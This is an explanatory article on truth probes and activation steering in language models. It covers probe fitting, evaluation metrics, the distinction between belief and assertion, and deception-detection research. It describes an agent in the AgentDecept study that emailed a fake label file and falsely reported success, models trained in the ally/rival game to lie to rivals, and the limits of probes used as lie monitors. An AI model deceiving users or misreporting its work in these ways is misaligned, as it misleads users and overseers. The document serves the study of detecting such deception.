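# When Truth Probes and Activation Steering Work in Language Models, and When They Fail

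## How truth probes and steering vectors work

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes some of a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a statement, and estimates whether the statement is true or whether the model treats it as true. Activation steering changes these activations as the model runs, usually by adding a fixed vector, to make the model answer more truthfully or honestly. Neither technique changes the model's weights, the parameters set during training. Both need access to the model's internals, so most published work uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

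### From a statement to a vector

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "The city of Paris is in France." comes to about eight of them. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process as a running sum: a layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. Each layer makes two additions. Its attention block gathers information from the current token and the tokens before it, and adds the result to the current token's vector. Its feed-forward block then processes that one vector alone and adds a second result. If h is the vector that enters the layer, then

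h_mid = h + attention(h and the vectors of earlier tokens)

h_next = h_mid + feedforward(h_mid)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value for one token after one layer is an activation, and most truth probes take these activations as input. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and samples the next token from them.

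Even a short sentence produces many activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers. An eight-token sentence therefore produces 256 activations, or about a million numbers. To get one vector per statement, Poulis and colleagues choose a layer and take the activation at the last token, which is always a full stop in their data. Attention only runs backwards through the text, so only the last position has access to the whole statement.

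There is experimental support for looking for truth in a model's activations at the full stop that ends a statement. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the model repeatedly, each time replacing one activation with its counterpart from a prompt that had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and recorded how far the model's output moved from FALSE toward TRUE. Three groups of activations mattered. One was over the name of the city, and another encoded the answer the model was about to give. Between them was a group over the end of the statement and its full stop. Marks and Tegmark interpreted this group as holding the model's assessment of the whole sentence, and trained their probes on activations from it.

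### Two linear probes

To build a probe, a researcher collects a model's activations for a few hundred or a few thousand statements labeled true or false. Each activation is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A linear probe is a direction w in that space, called the truth direction, chosen so that true statements tend to lie further along it than false ones. The probe's score for a new activation h is the dot product w·h, found by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products.

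The simplest way to find w is to average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the mean for true statements and μ₀ the mean for false ones. The probe also needs a threshold, and a natural choice is the score of the point halfway between the two means, w·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical question answering, uses this rule. It requires no optimisation because the two means determine it completely.

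Logistic regression, the other common method, searches for the direction. It adds a constant b to the score and converts the result into a probability:

p(true) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Training starts from arbitrary values of w and b and adjusts them to reduce a penalty for scores that are wrong or close to zero. The usual penalty, which *Telling FIBS* (2026) gives for its probes, is the average of log(1 + e^(−ys)) over the training examples, where s is the score including the constant and y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. An example whose score has size 3 adds about 0.05 to the sum if the sign is correct and about 3.05 if it is wrong. Training the probe does not change the language model.

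### Steering

The basic steering formula has one operation in it:

h' = h + αv

The steering vector v sets the direction of the change to the activations, and the coefficient α sets its size. A negative α reverses the direction. Often v is the difference of class means, which also serves as a probe, though some researchers use the w from a trained probe instead. Researchers also have to choose where to apply the vector. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) allows adding it either at every token, including the prompt, or only at the tokens the model generates.

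An α that works for one model can be useless for another because the scale of activations differs between models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that the variance of activations within a class, averaged over the dimensions, was about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. They therefore set the size of the push as a fraction of each activation's length, using 2% to 80% in two of their three models and fractions a tenth as large in Gemma.

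### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. In the training set, the activations for true statements average (2, 1) and those for false statements average (0, 1). The difference of means is w = (2, 0). The midpoint between the averages is (1, 1), whose score is 2×1 + 0×1 = 2, so the threshold is 2.

A new statement has the activation (1.6, 3). Its score is 2×1.6 + 0×3 = 3.2, which is above 2, so the probe classifies it as true. The second number is far from typical values in the training set, but it doesn't affect the score because the second entry of w is zero. Another statement, with activation (0.4, 1), scores 0.8, so the probe classifies it as false.

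Steering that second statement with v = (1, 0) and α = 1 changes its activation to (1.4, 1) and raises its score to 2.8, so the probe classifies it as true. This does not guarantee that the model's answer will change, because the remaining layers still have to process the altered activation and may make little use of the number that changed.

Marks and Tegmark ran this experiment on real models. They scaled each probe's direction so that, according to the probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. They then added or subtracted it while the model judged whether translations of Spanish words were correct. On their measure, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model judged false statements true as confidently as it judges true ones, or the reverse. For LLaMA-2-13B and probes trained on statements about cities, the logistic regression direction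 scored 0.13 for turning false into true and 0.19 for true into false. The difference of means direction scored 0.77 and 0.90, although both probes classified the translations about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the gap mostly closed, with 0.55 and 0.99 for logistic regression against 0.58 and 0.89 for the difference of means.

A good probe can make a poor steering vector, as a small change to the two-dimensional example shows. If the means stay the same but the two numbers rise and fall together within each class, with a variance of 1 each and a covariance of 0.8, a probe can use the second number to cancel some of the irrelevant variation in the first. The direction that best separates the classes is the inverse of the covariance matrix multiplied by the mean difference, which here points along (1, −0.8). Logistic regression finds the same direction, given enough data and equal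 spread in both classes. The class means are 3.3 standard deviations apart along this direction, compared with 2 along the plain difference of means, so it is the better probe. But it is a worse steering vector, because adding (1, −0.8) to an activation also lowers the second number, which is the same on average for true and false statements.

In all three models Sadeghi and Becker tested, the direction that worked best as a truth probe moved the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

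A statistically significant probe does not prove that the model uses the direction the probe finds. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a direction in a small Qwen model that predicted when the model would back down from an answer better than a control with shuffled labels did. Removing the direction left the behaviour unchanged.

### Measuring how well a probe works

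Most papers report a probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two false statements scores of 0.5 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs. The exception is the pair with 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

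An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe ranks examples in the reverse of the intended order, which is different from having no information. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". At layers 4 to 10, the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes separated true from false almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. Flipping the sign of their scores would produce an excellent detector, but a user with unlabelled text has no way of knowing when to flip it.

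AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which makes it convenient for comparing probes but can hide a practical failure. If every score on a new dataset is shifted up by 10 points, the AUROC stays the same, but a threshold chosen on the old dataset may now classify every statement as true. Measures that depend on the threshold, such as accuracy, can reveal this failure. Plain accuracy is misleading when one class is larger, however. With 90 true statements and 10 false ones, a classifier that labels everything true is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class, so the same classifier gets 100% on true statements, 0% on false ones and a balanced accuracy of 0.5. With the four scores above, balanced accuracy is 0.75 at a threshold of 0.6 and 0.5 at a threshold of 0.45, although the probe and its AUROC are the same.

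A lie is, roughly, an assertion the model believes to be false. For a lie detector, the error that usually matters most in practice is the false positive, an honest reply flagged as a lie. Suppose a company checks a million replies a day, of which 100 are lies. If the detector flags 1% of the honest replies, it produces about 10,000 false positives a day. Even if it also catches every lie, only about 1% of the flagged replies are lies. Researchers therefore often fix the false positive rate first. They score a large set of honest text, set the threshold so that only 1% of it scores higher, and then count how many lies score above the threshold.

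A probe with a high AUROC can still miss every lie when few false positives are allowed. Suppose that 2% of honest replies score above every lie and the other 98% score below every lie. The AUROC is 0.98, but a threshold that only 1% of honest replies exceed is also above every lie, so the probe catches none. Real probes can do much better. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) obtained AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, and their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with the threshold set at a 1% false positive rate. They set that threshold on chat unrelated to deception, so honest replies in a conversation about fraud, for example, could exceed it more than 1% of the time. They judged the performance too weak for a robust defence.

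### Origins and uses

The current line of work began in late 2022 with *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, in which Burns, Ye and colleagues found a truth direction without labels by requiring a statement and its negation to have opposite truth values. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network to sort true from false statements by their activations in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) shifted activations along truth-related directions while a model was writing its answer. Marks and Tegmark showed that simple true and false statements separate along a common direction in larger models.

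These researchers wanted a source of evidence besides the model's own output. Burns and colleagues pointed out that a model trained to imitate human writing may reproduce human errors, and that a model trained to produce text that people rate highly may make errors the raters cannot detect. There were also signs that models contained information their answers left out. Li and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, and found a 40% gap between the accuracy of a probe on the model's activations and the accuracy of its answers. Steering was an attempt to close that gap with a few hundred labelled examples and no retraining. Azaria and Mitchell had the more modest aim of running a classifier alongside the model and marking or deleting statements that the classifier scored as false.

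Deliberate deception adds a further reason, because a model's output can look harmless while its internal reasoning is not. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore consider monitoring outputs alone insufficient. This concern has become more practical as models carry out long tasks for people, who often see only the final report. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to return a cabinet bought online and forward the return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent told the user. Another created a text file, gave it the original file's name, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second run scored higher for task completion, and only a comparison with the earlier tool output showed that its report was false.

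## Deciding whether to measure truth, belief or assertion

A probe learns to predict the "true" and "false" labels in its training set, but a high score may mean that the sentence is true, that the model believes it, that the model would assert it in this context, or that the user expects to hear it. These four usually agree for simple facts such as the location of Paris, so we can't tell from a probe's accuracy on such facts which of them it tracks.

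### Four labels for one sentence

Many people believe the sentence "Humans have exactly five senses," but it is false because humans also sense balance and temperature, among other things. The table gives four situations in which a model might deal with this sentence.

| Situation | Is it true? | Does the model believe it? | Does the model assert it? | Does the user expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
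| A well-informed model answers a biologist | No | No | No | No |
| The same model writes an answer key for a teacher who wants "five" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same model corrects a user who is sure the answer is five | No | No | No | Yes |
| A model that has learned the misconception answers a biologist | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A perfect truth probe would give the sentence a low score in every case. A belief probe would give it a high score only in the misinformed model. An assertion probe would also give it a high score in the answer key. An expectation probe would give it a high score for the teacher and for the user who is sure the answer is five.

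Researchers need a probe that tracks truth if they want to check facts. To detect lies, they need to measure what the model believes and compare it with what the model asserted. A probe that tracks only assertion adds little, since anyone can read the model's output.

In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues test these distinctions by comparing the ground truth (T), the model's belief (B) and its statement (S). The model is inaccurate if B differs from T. It lies if S differs from B and it intends the listener to accept S. They define belief by behaviour, as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing presses it to deceive. To find B, they ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record no belief. To find S, they put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement,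 such as writing a press release for a company with something to hide.

Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). A benchmark that only checks answers against the facts can therefore make a more knowledgeable model look more honest. The behavioural definition of belief can also mislead, because a model trained to hide a fact might deny it just as consistently under neutral questioning.

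Belief is also hard to identify when a model changes its answer during a conversation. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that is asked whether *T. rex* lived closer in time to *Stegosaurus* or to humans. The model correctly answers humans, and the user politely doubts it. In one continuation the model apologises and switches to *Stegosaurus*, and in another it keeps its answer. The truth and the user's doubt are the same in both, but the assertions differ. The model that switched may have treated the doubt as evidence and changed its belief too, but we can't tell from the transcript. Gemma-3-4B switched from a correct to an incorrect answer on 21% of the TruthfulQA questions. Genadi and colleagues found that the direction that predicted these switches had little overlap with "truthful" directions from earlier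 research, so a truth probe may not detect them.

Expectation is the easiest of the four to overlook. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) separated it from truth by telling a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement became the unexpected one. Most of the probes they tried failed in this setting.

### Whether probes find beliefs

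Early probing papers often described their results in terms of what a model knows or believes. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argued in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* that nobody had yet shown that probes measure either. Part of their evidence was that probes failed on negated sentences, but their main argument would apply even to a probe that handled negation well.

To train and test a supervised probe, a researcher needs sentences whose truth is settled. That excludes "We are morally responsible for our choices" and most claims about the effects of a higher minimum wage. The true sentences that remain are usually also easy to verify online, commonly believed and accepted by scientists, so a probe that tracks any of these properties will score about as well as one that tracks truth. The probes would differ on disputed or unknown claims, but nobody has labels for those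 claims to check the probes against.

Labelling errors can favour probes for the wrong property. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's set of scientific facts contained a sentence listing the five human senses. If this false but widely believed sentence is labelled "true", a probe for common belief will score better on it than a probe for truth.

The method of Burns and colleagues uses no labels. Instead, it requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. This requirement alone cannot distinguish truth from common belief, because both fit it. For example, if most people believe that the earth is round, most people reject the claim that it is not.

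A probe's probabilities also don't have to match the model's confidence. Burns and colleagues' method penalises a probe by the square of the smaller of its two probabilities, to stop it from giving 0.5 every time. The penalty is 0.16 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore pushes the probe toward certainty even if the model is unsure.

The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, have argued that a language model only predicts which words follow which, and so has no beliefs for a probe to find. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means it uses to reach it. An investor may care only about profit and still need beliefs about companies to make one. Similarly, keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text, because much of its training text describes the world.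 This reply shows that a language model could have beliefs, but not that any model does. Levinstein and Herrmann accept this and treat the question as largely empirical. They note that some tasks create little pressure to form accurate beliefs, or any beliefs at all.

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for calling something inside a model a belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). A representation can meet each criterion to varying degrees.

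Accuracy means that the probe's readings should mostly be correct on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. Beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well, and false ones would not. The criterion does not require accuracy on every subject. Similarly, an interpreter of an unknown language would start with remarks about whether it is raining before trying to interpret remarks about monetary policy.

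Coherence means that the probe's readings should be consistent with each other. If the probe indicates that the model believes "the cup is to the right of the dog", it should indicate the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup" and the opposite for the negation. Readings for combined statements, such as two facts joined by "and", should also be consistent with the readings for their parts. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but in a coherent set of beliefs the probabilities of even and odd should add up to 1.

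Uniformity means that one way of reading the representation should work across subjects. If the same direction in activation space means "true" for cities and "false" for numbers, the reading method is not uniform, even though the representation contains the information. Herrmann and Levinstein include this criterion because, without it, nobody could trust the probe on a subject that has no labels.

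Use means that the model should rely on the representation when it produces its output. In one of their examples, a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If an intervention makes the model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and the model then recommends a newspaper, the representation was functioning partly as a belief. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. If an intervention changes the representation of a noun from plural to singular, the model should choose "is" over "are". But the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal, since true beliefs are as useful for deceiving as for speaking honestly.

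In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied the four criteria to a range of models. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behaviour, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as use. Coherence was only moderate. Training probes on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects, which supports uniformity. The results were most encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, on some standard philosophical accounts, language models can have beliefs. One such account is minimal functionalism, on which a state is a belief if it plays a belief's basic role.

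These four results are considerably better evidence than Levinstein and Herrmann had in 2023, but two of them could be interpreted differently. Steering along a direction that represents what to assert in a given context would also change the model's answers, so an effect on behaviour does not by itself distinguish belief from assertion. And even if a consistent direction emerges from varied training data, a probe trained on one subject may not find it. Coherence is also only moderate, so two phrasings of one fact can lead to different conclusions about what the model believes.

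### Why a probe and an answer can disagree

If a model gives an answer that a probe marks as false, the model does not necessarily know that the answer is false. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Dissonance*, using GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both now very old. In their illustration, a model asked "Is Sting a police officer?" gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, while the probe puts the chance that "yes" is correct at 0.1.

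Liu and colleagues compared a probe's answers with the model's own on three sets of questions. The probe, a logistic regression on the model's last hidden state, was more accurate on all three, but by very different amounts. For GPT-J, accuracy rose from 61.8% with the model's own answers to 62.5% with the probe on general yes-or-no questions, from 84.1% to 88.6% on science exam questions, and from 50.4% to 71.0% on true and false claims written by crowdworkers.

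They then sorted the disagreements by how confident each source was, dividing the probabilities into thirds. They called a disagreement confabulation when the model was confidently wrong and the probe was unsure, and heterogeneity when one source was confident and correct on questions where the other was unsure. They reserved "deception", in quotation marks, for cases where the probe was confidently right and the model was confidently wrong. Even this pattern doesn't show that the model lied, because it isn't evidence of an intent to mislead.

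The "deception" pattern was common only on the crowdworkers' claims, where the probe also made many errors. Elsewhere, the probe or the model had low confidence in most disagreements. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, which means its confidence was closer to how often it was right. This is to be expected, because the probe had learned from labelled examples of the task and the model had not. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers too, its answers beat the probe's by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and by 4.0 on the crowdworkers' claims, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on the general questions.

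The probe and the model's answers also had different strengths. A weighted average of their probabilities raised GPT-J's accuracy on the science questions to 90.5%, higher than either achieved alone. If the model had simply been withholding information the probe detected, including its answers in the average should not have helped.

Liu and colleagues used one prompt format per experiment and expected better prompts to change the mix of disagreements, so their proportions are weak evidence about current models. The alternative explanations still apply, so the 40% gap that Li and colleagues found between a probe and LLaMA-7B's answers, for instance, does not by itself show that the model was hiding what it knew. A researcher needs separate evidence of what the model believes before calling a disagreement a lie.

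### Correct answers and answers the model endorses

Truth and belief are difficult to separate because a capable model's beliefs are usually true. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) looks for cases where the two differ. Lu had four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answer questions about mathematics and film actors, each question eight times, and kept one correct and one incorrect answer per question. The model then judged whether each answer was correct. Lu discarded pairs in which the model was unsure about either answer, with a probability of "yes" between 0.3 and 0.7.

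A truth probe can be distinguished from a probe for the model's own judgement by using correct answers that the model judges wrong and wrong answers that it judges correct, such as 197 for 14 × 14. The truth probe should score the correct answers higher, and the judgement probe should score the wrong ones higher. Lu took the activations at the end of each answer, before the request to judge it.

A difference-of-means probe trained only on whether answers were correct still followed the model's judgement. Lu fitted the probe on one subject and tested it on the other, in both directions for each model, for eight tests in total. Across these tests, the chance that a wrong answer the model endorsed outscored a correct answer it rejected ranged from 0.567 to 0.874. The probe's AUROC for detecting truth on these cases was therefore only 0.126 to 0.433.

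A small calculation shows how this can happen even when the training data contain some conflict cases, as Lu's did. Suppose that being correct shifts an activation by a vector t and that being endorsed shifts it by a vector b, at right angles to t. If the model endorses 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, the difference of means is

w = t + (0.8 − 0.2)b = t + 0.6b

A rejected correct answer differs from an endorsed wrong one by t − b. Its score is therefore higher by

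w·(t − b) = |t|² − 0.6|b|²

If t has length 1 and b has length 2, this comes to 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, so the wrong answer gets the higher score. If both classes had equal shares of endorsed answers, the b term in w would disappear and the truth probe would rank the pair correctly.

Lu also tried a version of that remedy that compares correct with incorrect answers separately among those the model endorsed and those it rejected, then averages the two differences. On the conflict cases in the other subject, this direction still tended to score incorrect answers above correct ones in all eight tests, with AUROCs of 0.167 to 0.441. The matching direction for the model's own judgement scored 0.572 to 0.928. Balancing the labels therefore removed a known source of confusion but did not produce a usable truth probe. When a model is confidently wrong, its activations may not contain the correct answer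 in a form that a linear probe trained on one subject can detect in another.

These cases were selected, and Lu does not estimate how common they are in ordinary use. The model's judgement is also an imperfect measure of belief, because it may partly reflect how familiar or fluent an answer is. Even so, a probe that predicts correctness on a new subject may be detecting the model's opinion of its answer, in which case it will miss the errors the model is sure about.

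### The ally and rival game

Lie detection can also confuse what is true with what the situation calls for the model to say. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this confusion in a simple game. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial, so no letter always means 1.

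Each trial has a true value and a prescribed answer:

| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the labels for the truth and the prescribed answer are identical, so fitting a probe to each on the same activations produces the same probe twice. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Adding more ally trials or testing on held-out ones would not distinguish the two, because the labels agree there as well.

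On rival trials the labels are opposites, which fixes the relation between the two AUROCs. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.6 to two rival trials where the bit is 1, and scores of 0.5 and 0.9 to two where it is 0. The trial with bit 1 scores higher in only one of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. For the prescribed answer, positives and negatives swap places. The other three pairs now count as correct, and the AUROC is 0.75. In general,

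AUROC for prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

This follows from the labels alone, whatever the model does. It does not determine which of the two will be high.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on the game with rewards until it gave a false answer on every rival trial in the evaluation. A logistic regression probe fitted on ally trials, using the final layer at the last position of the prompt, then had an average AUROC on rival trials of 0.006 for truth and 0.994 for the prescribed answer, across three training runs. A new probe fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations. A linear probe could therefore still read the truth from them, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide it.

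The mixed probe could not have succeeded by taking a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role. The bit is 1 when the prescribed answer is 1 and the user is an ally, or when the answer is 0 and the user is a rival, and no weighted sum can separate these two cases from the other two.

The same contrast appeared without reward training, when Jayabahu instructed Gemma-2-9B to deceive rivals. The ally-fitted probe scored 0.015 and the mixed one 1.000. But two other models learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. A probe fitted on ally trials can therefore follow either label, and you can't tell which from the ally trials.

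In another experiment, Jayabahu compared different wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals, using Llama-3.1-8B and a simpler game without the letter code. Most of the apparent difference between wordings came from refitting the probe for each one. Probes fitted separately on each wording's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, and the low scores could be misread as evidence that some wordings reversed the model's representation of truth. A single probe, fitted under one wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, even though both classified every held-out ally trial correctly.

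Freezing a probe is sometimes worse than refitting it. When Jayabahu applied a frozen probe to a version of the game where the model must work out the bit by comparing two numbers, the probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Reporting both frozen and refitted results lets readers see whether a difference depends on refitting.

In the main results, the prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything the model has concluded. The version with two numbers partly addresses this concern, because the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. But no model reliably deceived rivals in that version, so the evidence that a probe can still find the truth when a model always lies comes only from prompts that state the bit.

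The mixed probe also had more training examples, roughly 700 against 350, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The results therefore show that a probe could recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. They also do not show that the model used the direction. Adding it to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model, at the strengths Jayabahu tried, made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

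The labelled rival trials are the hardest requirement for someone monitoring a deployed model to meet, because they are examples of the model deceiving someone, and a developer who has not yet caught the model doing so may have none. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains the low scores other researchers have reported for deception probes. A score below chance has at least two possible explanations, and a developer cannot tell which applies using only data from honest contexts.

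### Choosing examples that separate the labels

Training data for a probe should include examples where the plausible labels differ. Before fitting the probe, a researcher can write down each of these labels for every example: whether the statement is true, what the model answers under neutral questioning, what it asserts in this context and what the user expects. If two of these labels match on every example, the researcher can't tell from that data which one the probe has learned, whatever the fitting method.

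Each distinction needs its own kind of example. False claims that the model endorses separate truth from belief. Facts that it states correctly when asked neutrally, but contradicts under pressure or in role-play, separate belief from assertion. Examples in which the user expects a wrong answer help to separate the user's expectation from the other three, provided that the model sometimes corrects the user.

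A few such cases are not enough. If the labels for truth and belief differ on only 30 of 1,000 examples, a probe that tracks belief perfectly will be 97% accurate as a truth probe, and its overall score won't show that it is tracking belief. The training set should therefore balance the combinations of labels as far as possible. The test should also report accuracy on the conflicting cases separately, because Lu's results show that a probe can follow the wrong label even after balancing.

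## Choosing training statements and a fitting method

Language models learn to predict the next token, so it isn't obvious why their activations should separate true statements from false ones. The reason matters when building a probe, because if a model separates simple facts by a shortcut, a probe trained only on simple facts may learn the shortcut and fail on other sentences.

### How a truth direction could form

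One proposal starts from the observation that falsehoods tend to appear together. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to claim that the earth is flat, so a model that recognises the first falsehood can predict the second more accurately. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles. Annotators had marked 2.1% of the events in the articles as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This evidence is indirect because an event that an article correctly says did not happen also counts as false, such as the collapse in "the bank did not collapse".

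Ravfogel and colleagues then built the smallest model in which the effect could appear. Each training sequence has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that notices whether the first attribute is correct therefore knows whether to rely on its memory for the second. With a very large number of possible attributes, this knowledge reduces the prediction loss by

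H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The model has a single attention layer, which averages contributions from the tokens so far, and a normalisation step, which divides the result by its length. Suppose the subjects are countries and the attributes are their capitals. After training, each token adds the vector of its correct partner and subtracts its own. For the true pair "France, Paris", the contributions are

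France: + Paris − France

Paris: + France − Paris

and they cancel. For the false pair "France, Rome", they are

France: + Paris − France

Rome: + Italy − Rome

and nothing cancels. If the four vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, their sum has length 2.

A linear probe cannot use this difference until the activations are normalised, because the sums for false pairs point in many directions around zero. Suppose the activation also has a component of size 1 that is the same in every sequence. After a true pair, the whole vector has length 1, so dividing by the length leaves this component at 1. After a false pair, the length is √(1 + 4), or about 2.24, so the component shrinks to about 0.45. A threshold of 0.7 on that component then separates true from false. Normalisation also shrinks the scores for the next attribute after a false pair, which appropriately makes the model less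 confident.

In a version where the model learned all its parameters and 99% of sequences were true, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. Truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500 batches. This change was quite abrupt, and at roughly the same time the model became less confident in its memorised answers after a false pair. When every sequence was true, no truth direction appeared. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences also memorised first and separated true from false later.

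The theory also predicts that false context makes full-sized models less likely to give correct answers. Llama-3-8B gave the correct completion about 4.55 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference of means to its activations tended to raise that probability again. These results fit the theory, but they don't show that Llama computes truth in the same way. Ravfogel and colleagues describe theirs as one possible mechanism.

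The small model also can't distinguish truth from common belief, because its "true" attribute is the one that most often follows the subject in training. Since its sequences never contain the word "not", it only has to detect whether a subject and an attribute belong together. "Paris" and "France" also belong together in "Paris is not in France", which is false.

### Fitting a probe with and without labels

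Researchers developed the main fitting methods in 2022 and 2023 on models that are now very old, so the accuracies below are useful mainly for comparing methods.

According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell's probe was a neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They fitted it separately to activations from five layers of OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth. This guards against a probe that learns only the vocabulary of one subject, but all their training statements were affirmative.

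The label-free method of Burns and colleagues is called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). To stop the probe from simply reading the last word, it subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" example and the average "No" activation from every "No" example. It then trains a linear probe, with a sigmoid to turn scores into probabilities, to minimise the average of

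(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalizes inconsistent answers, and the second penalizes unsure ones. If the probe assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss is 0.25 if both probabilities are 0.5, and 1.45 if both are 0.9.

The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". If a probe's probabilities add up to 1, swapping them leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues evaluated their probes using whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They also suggested a way to choose the assignment without labels, using statements joined by "and".

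Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers reached 67.2% after an adjustment for bias toward one answer, and logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%. Starting prompts with wrongly answered questions reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

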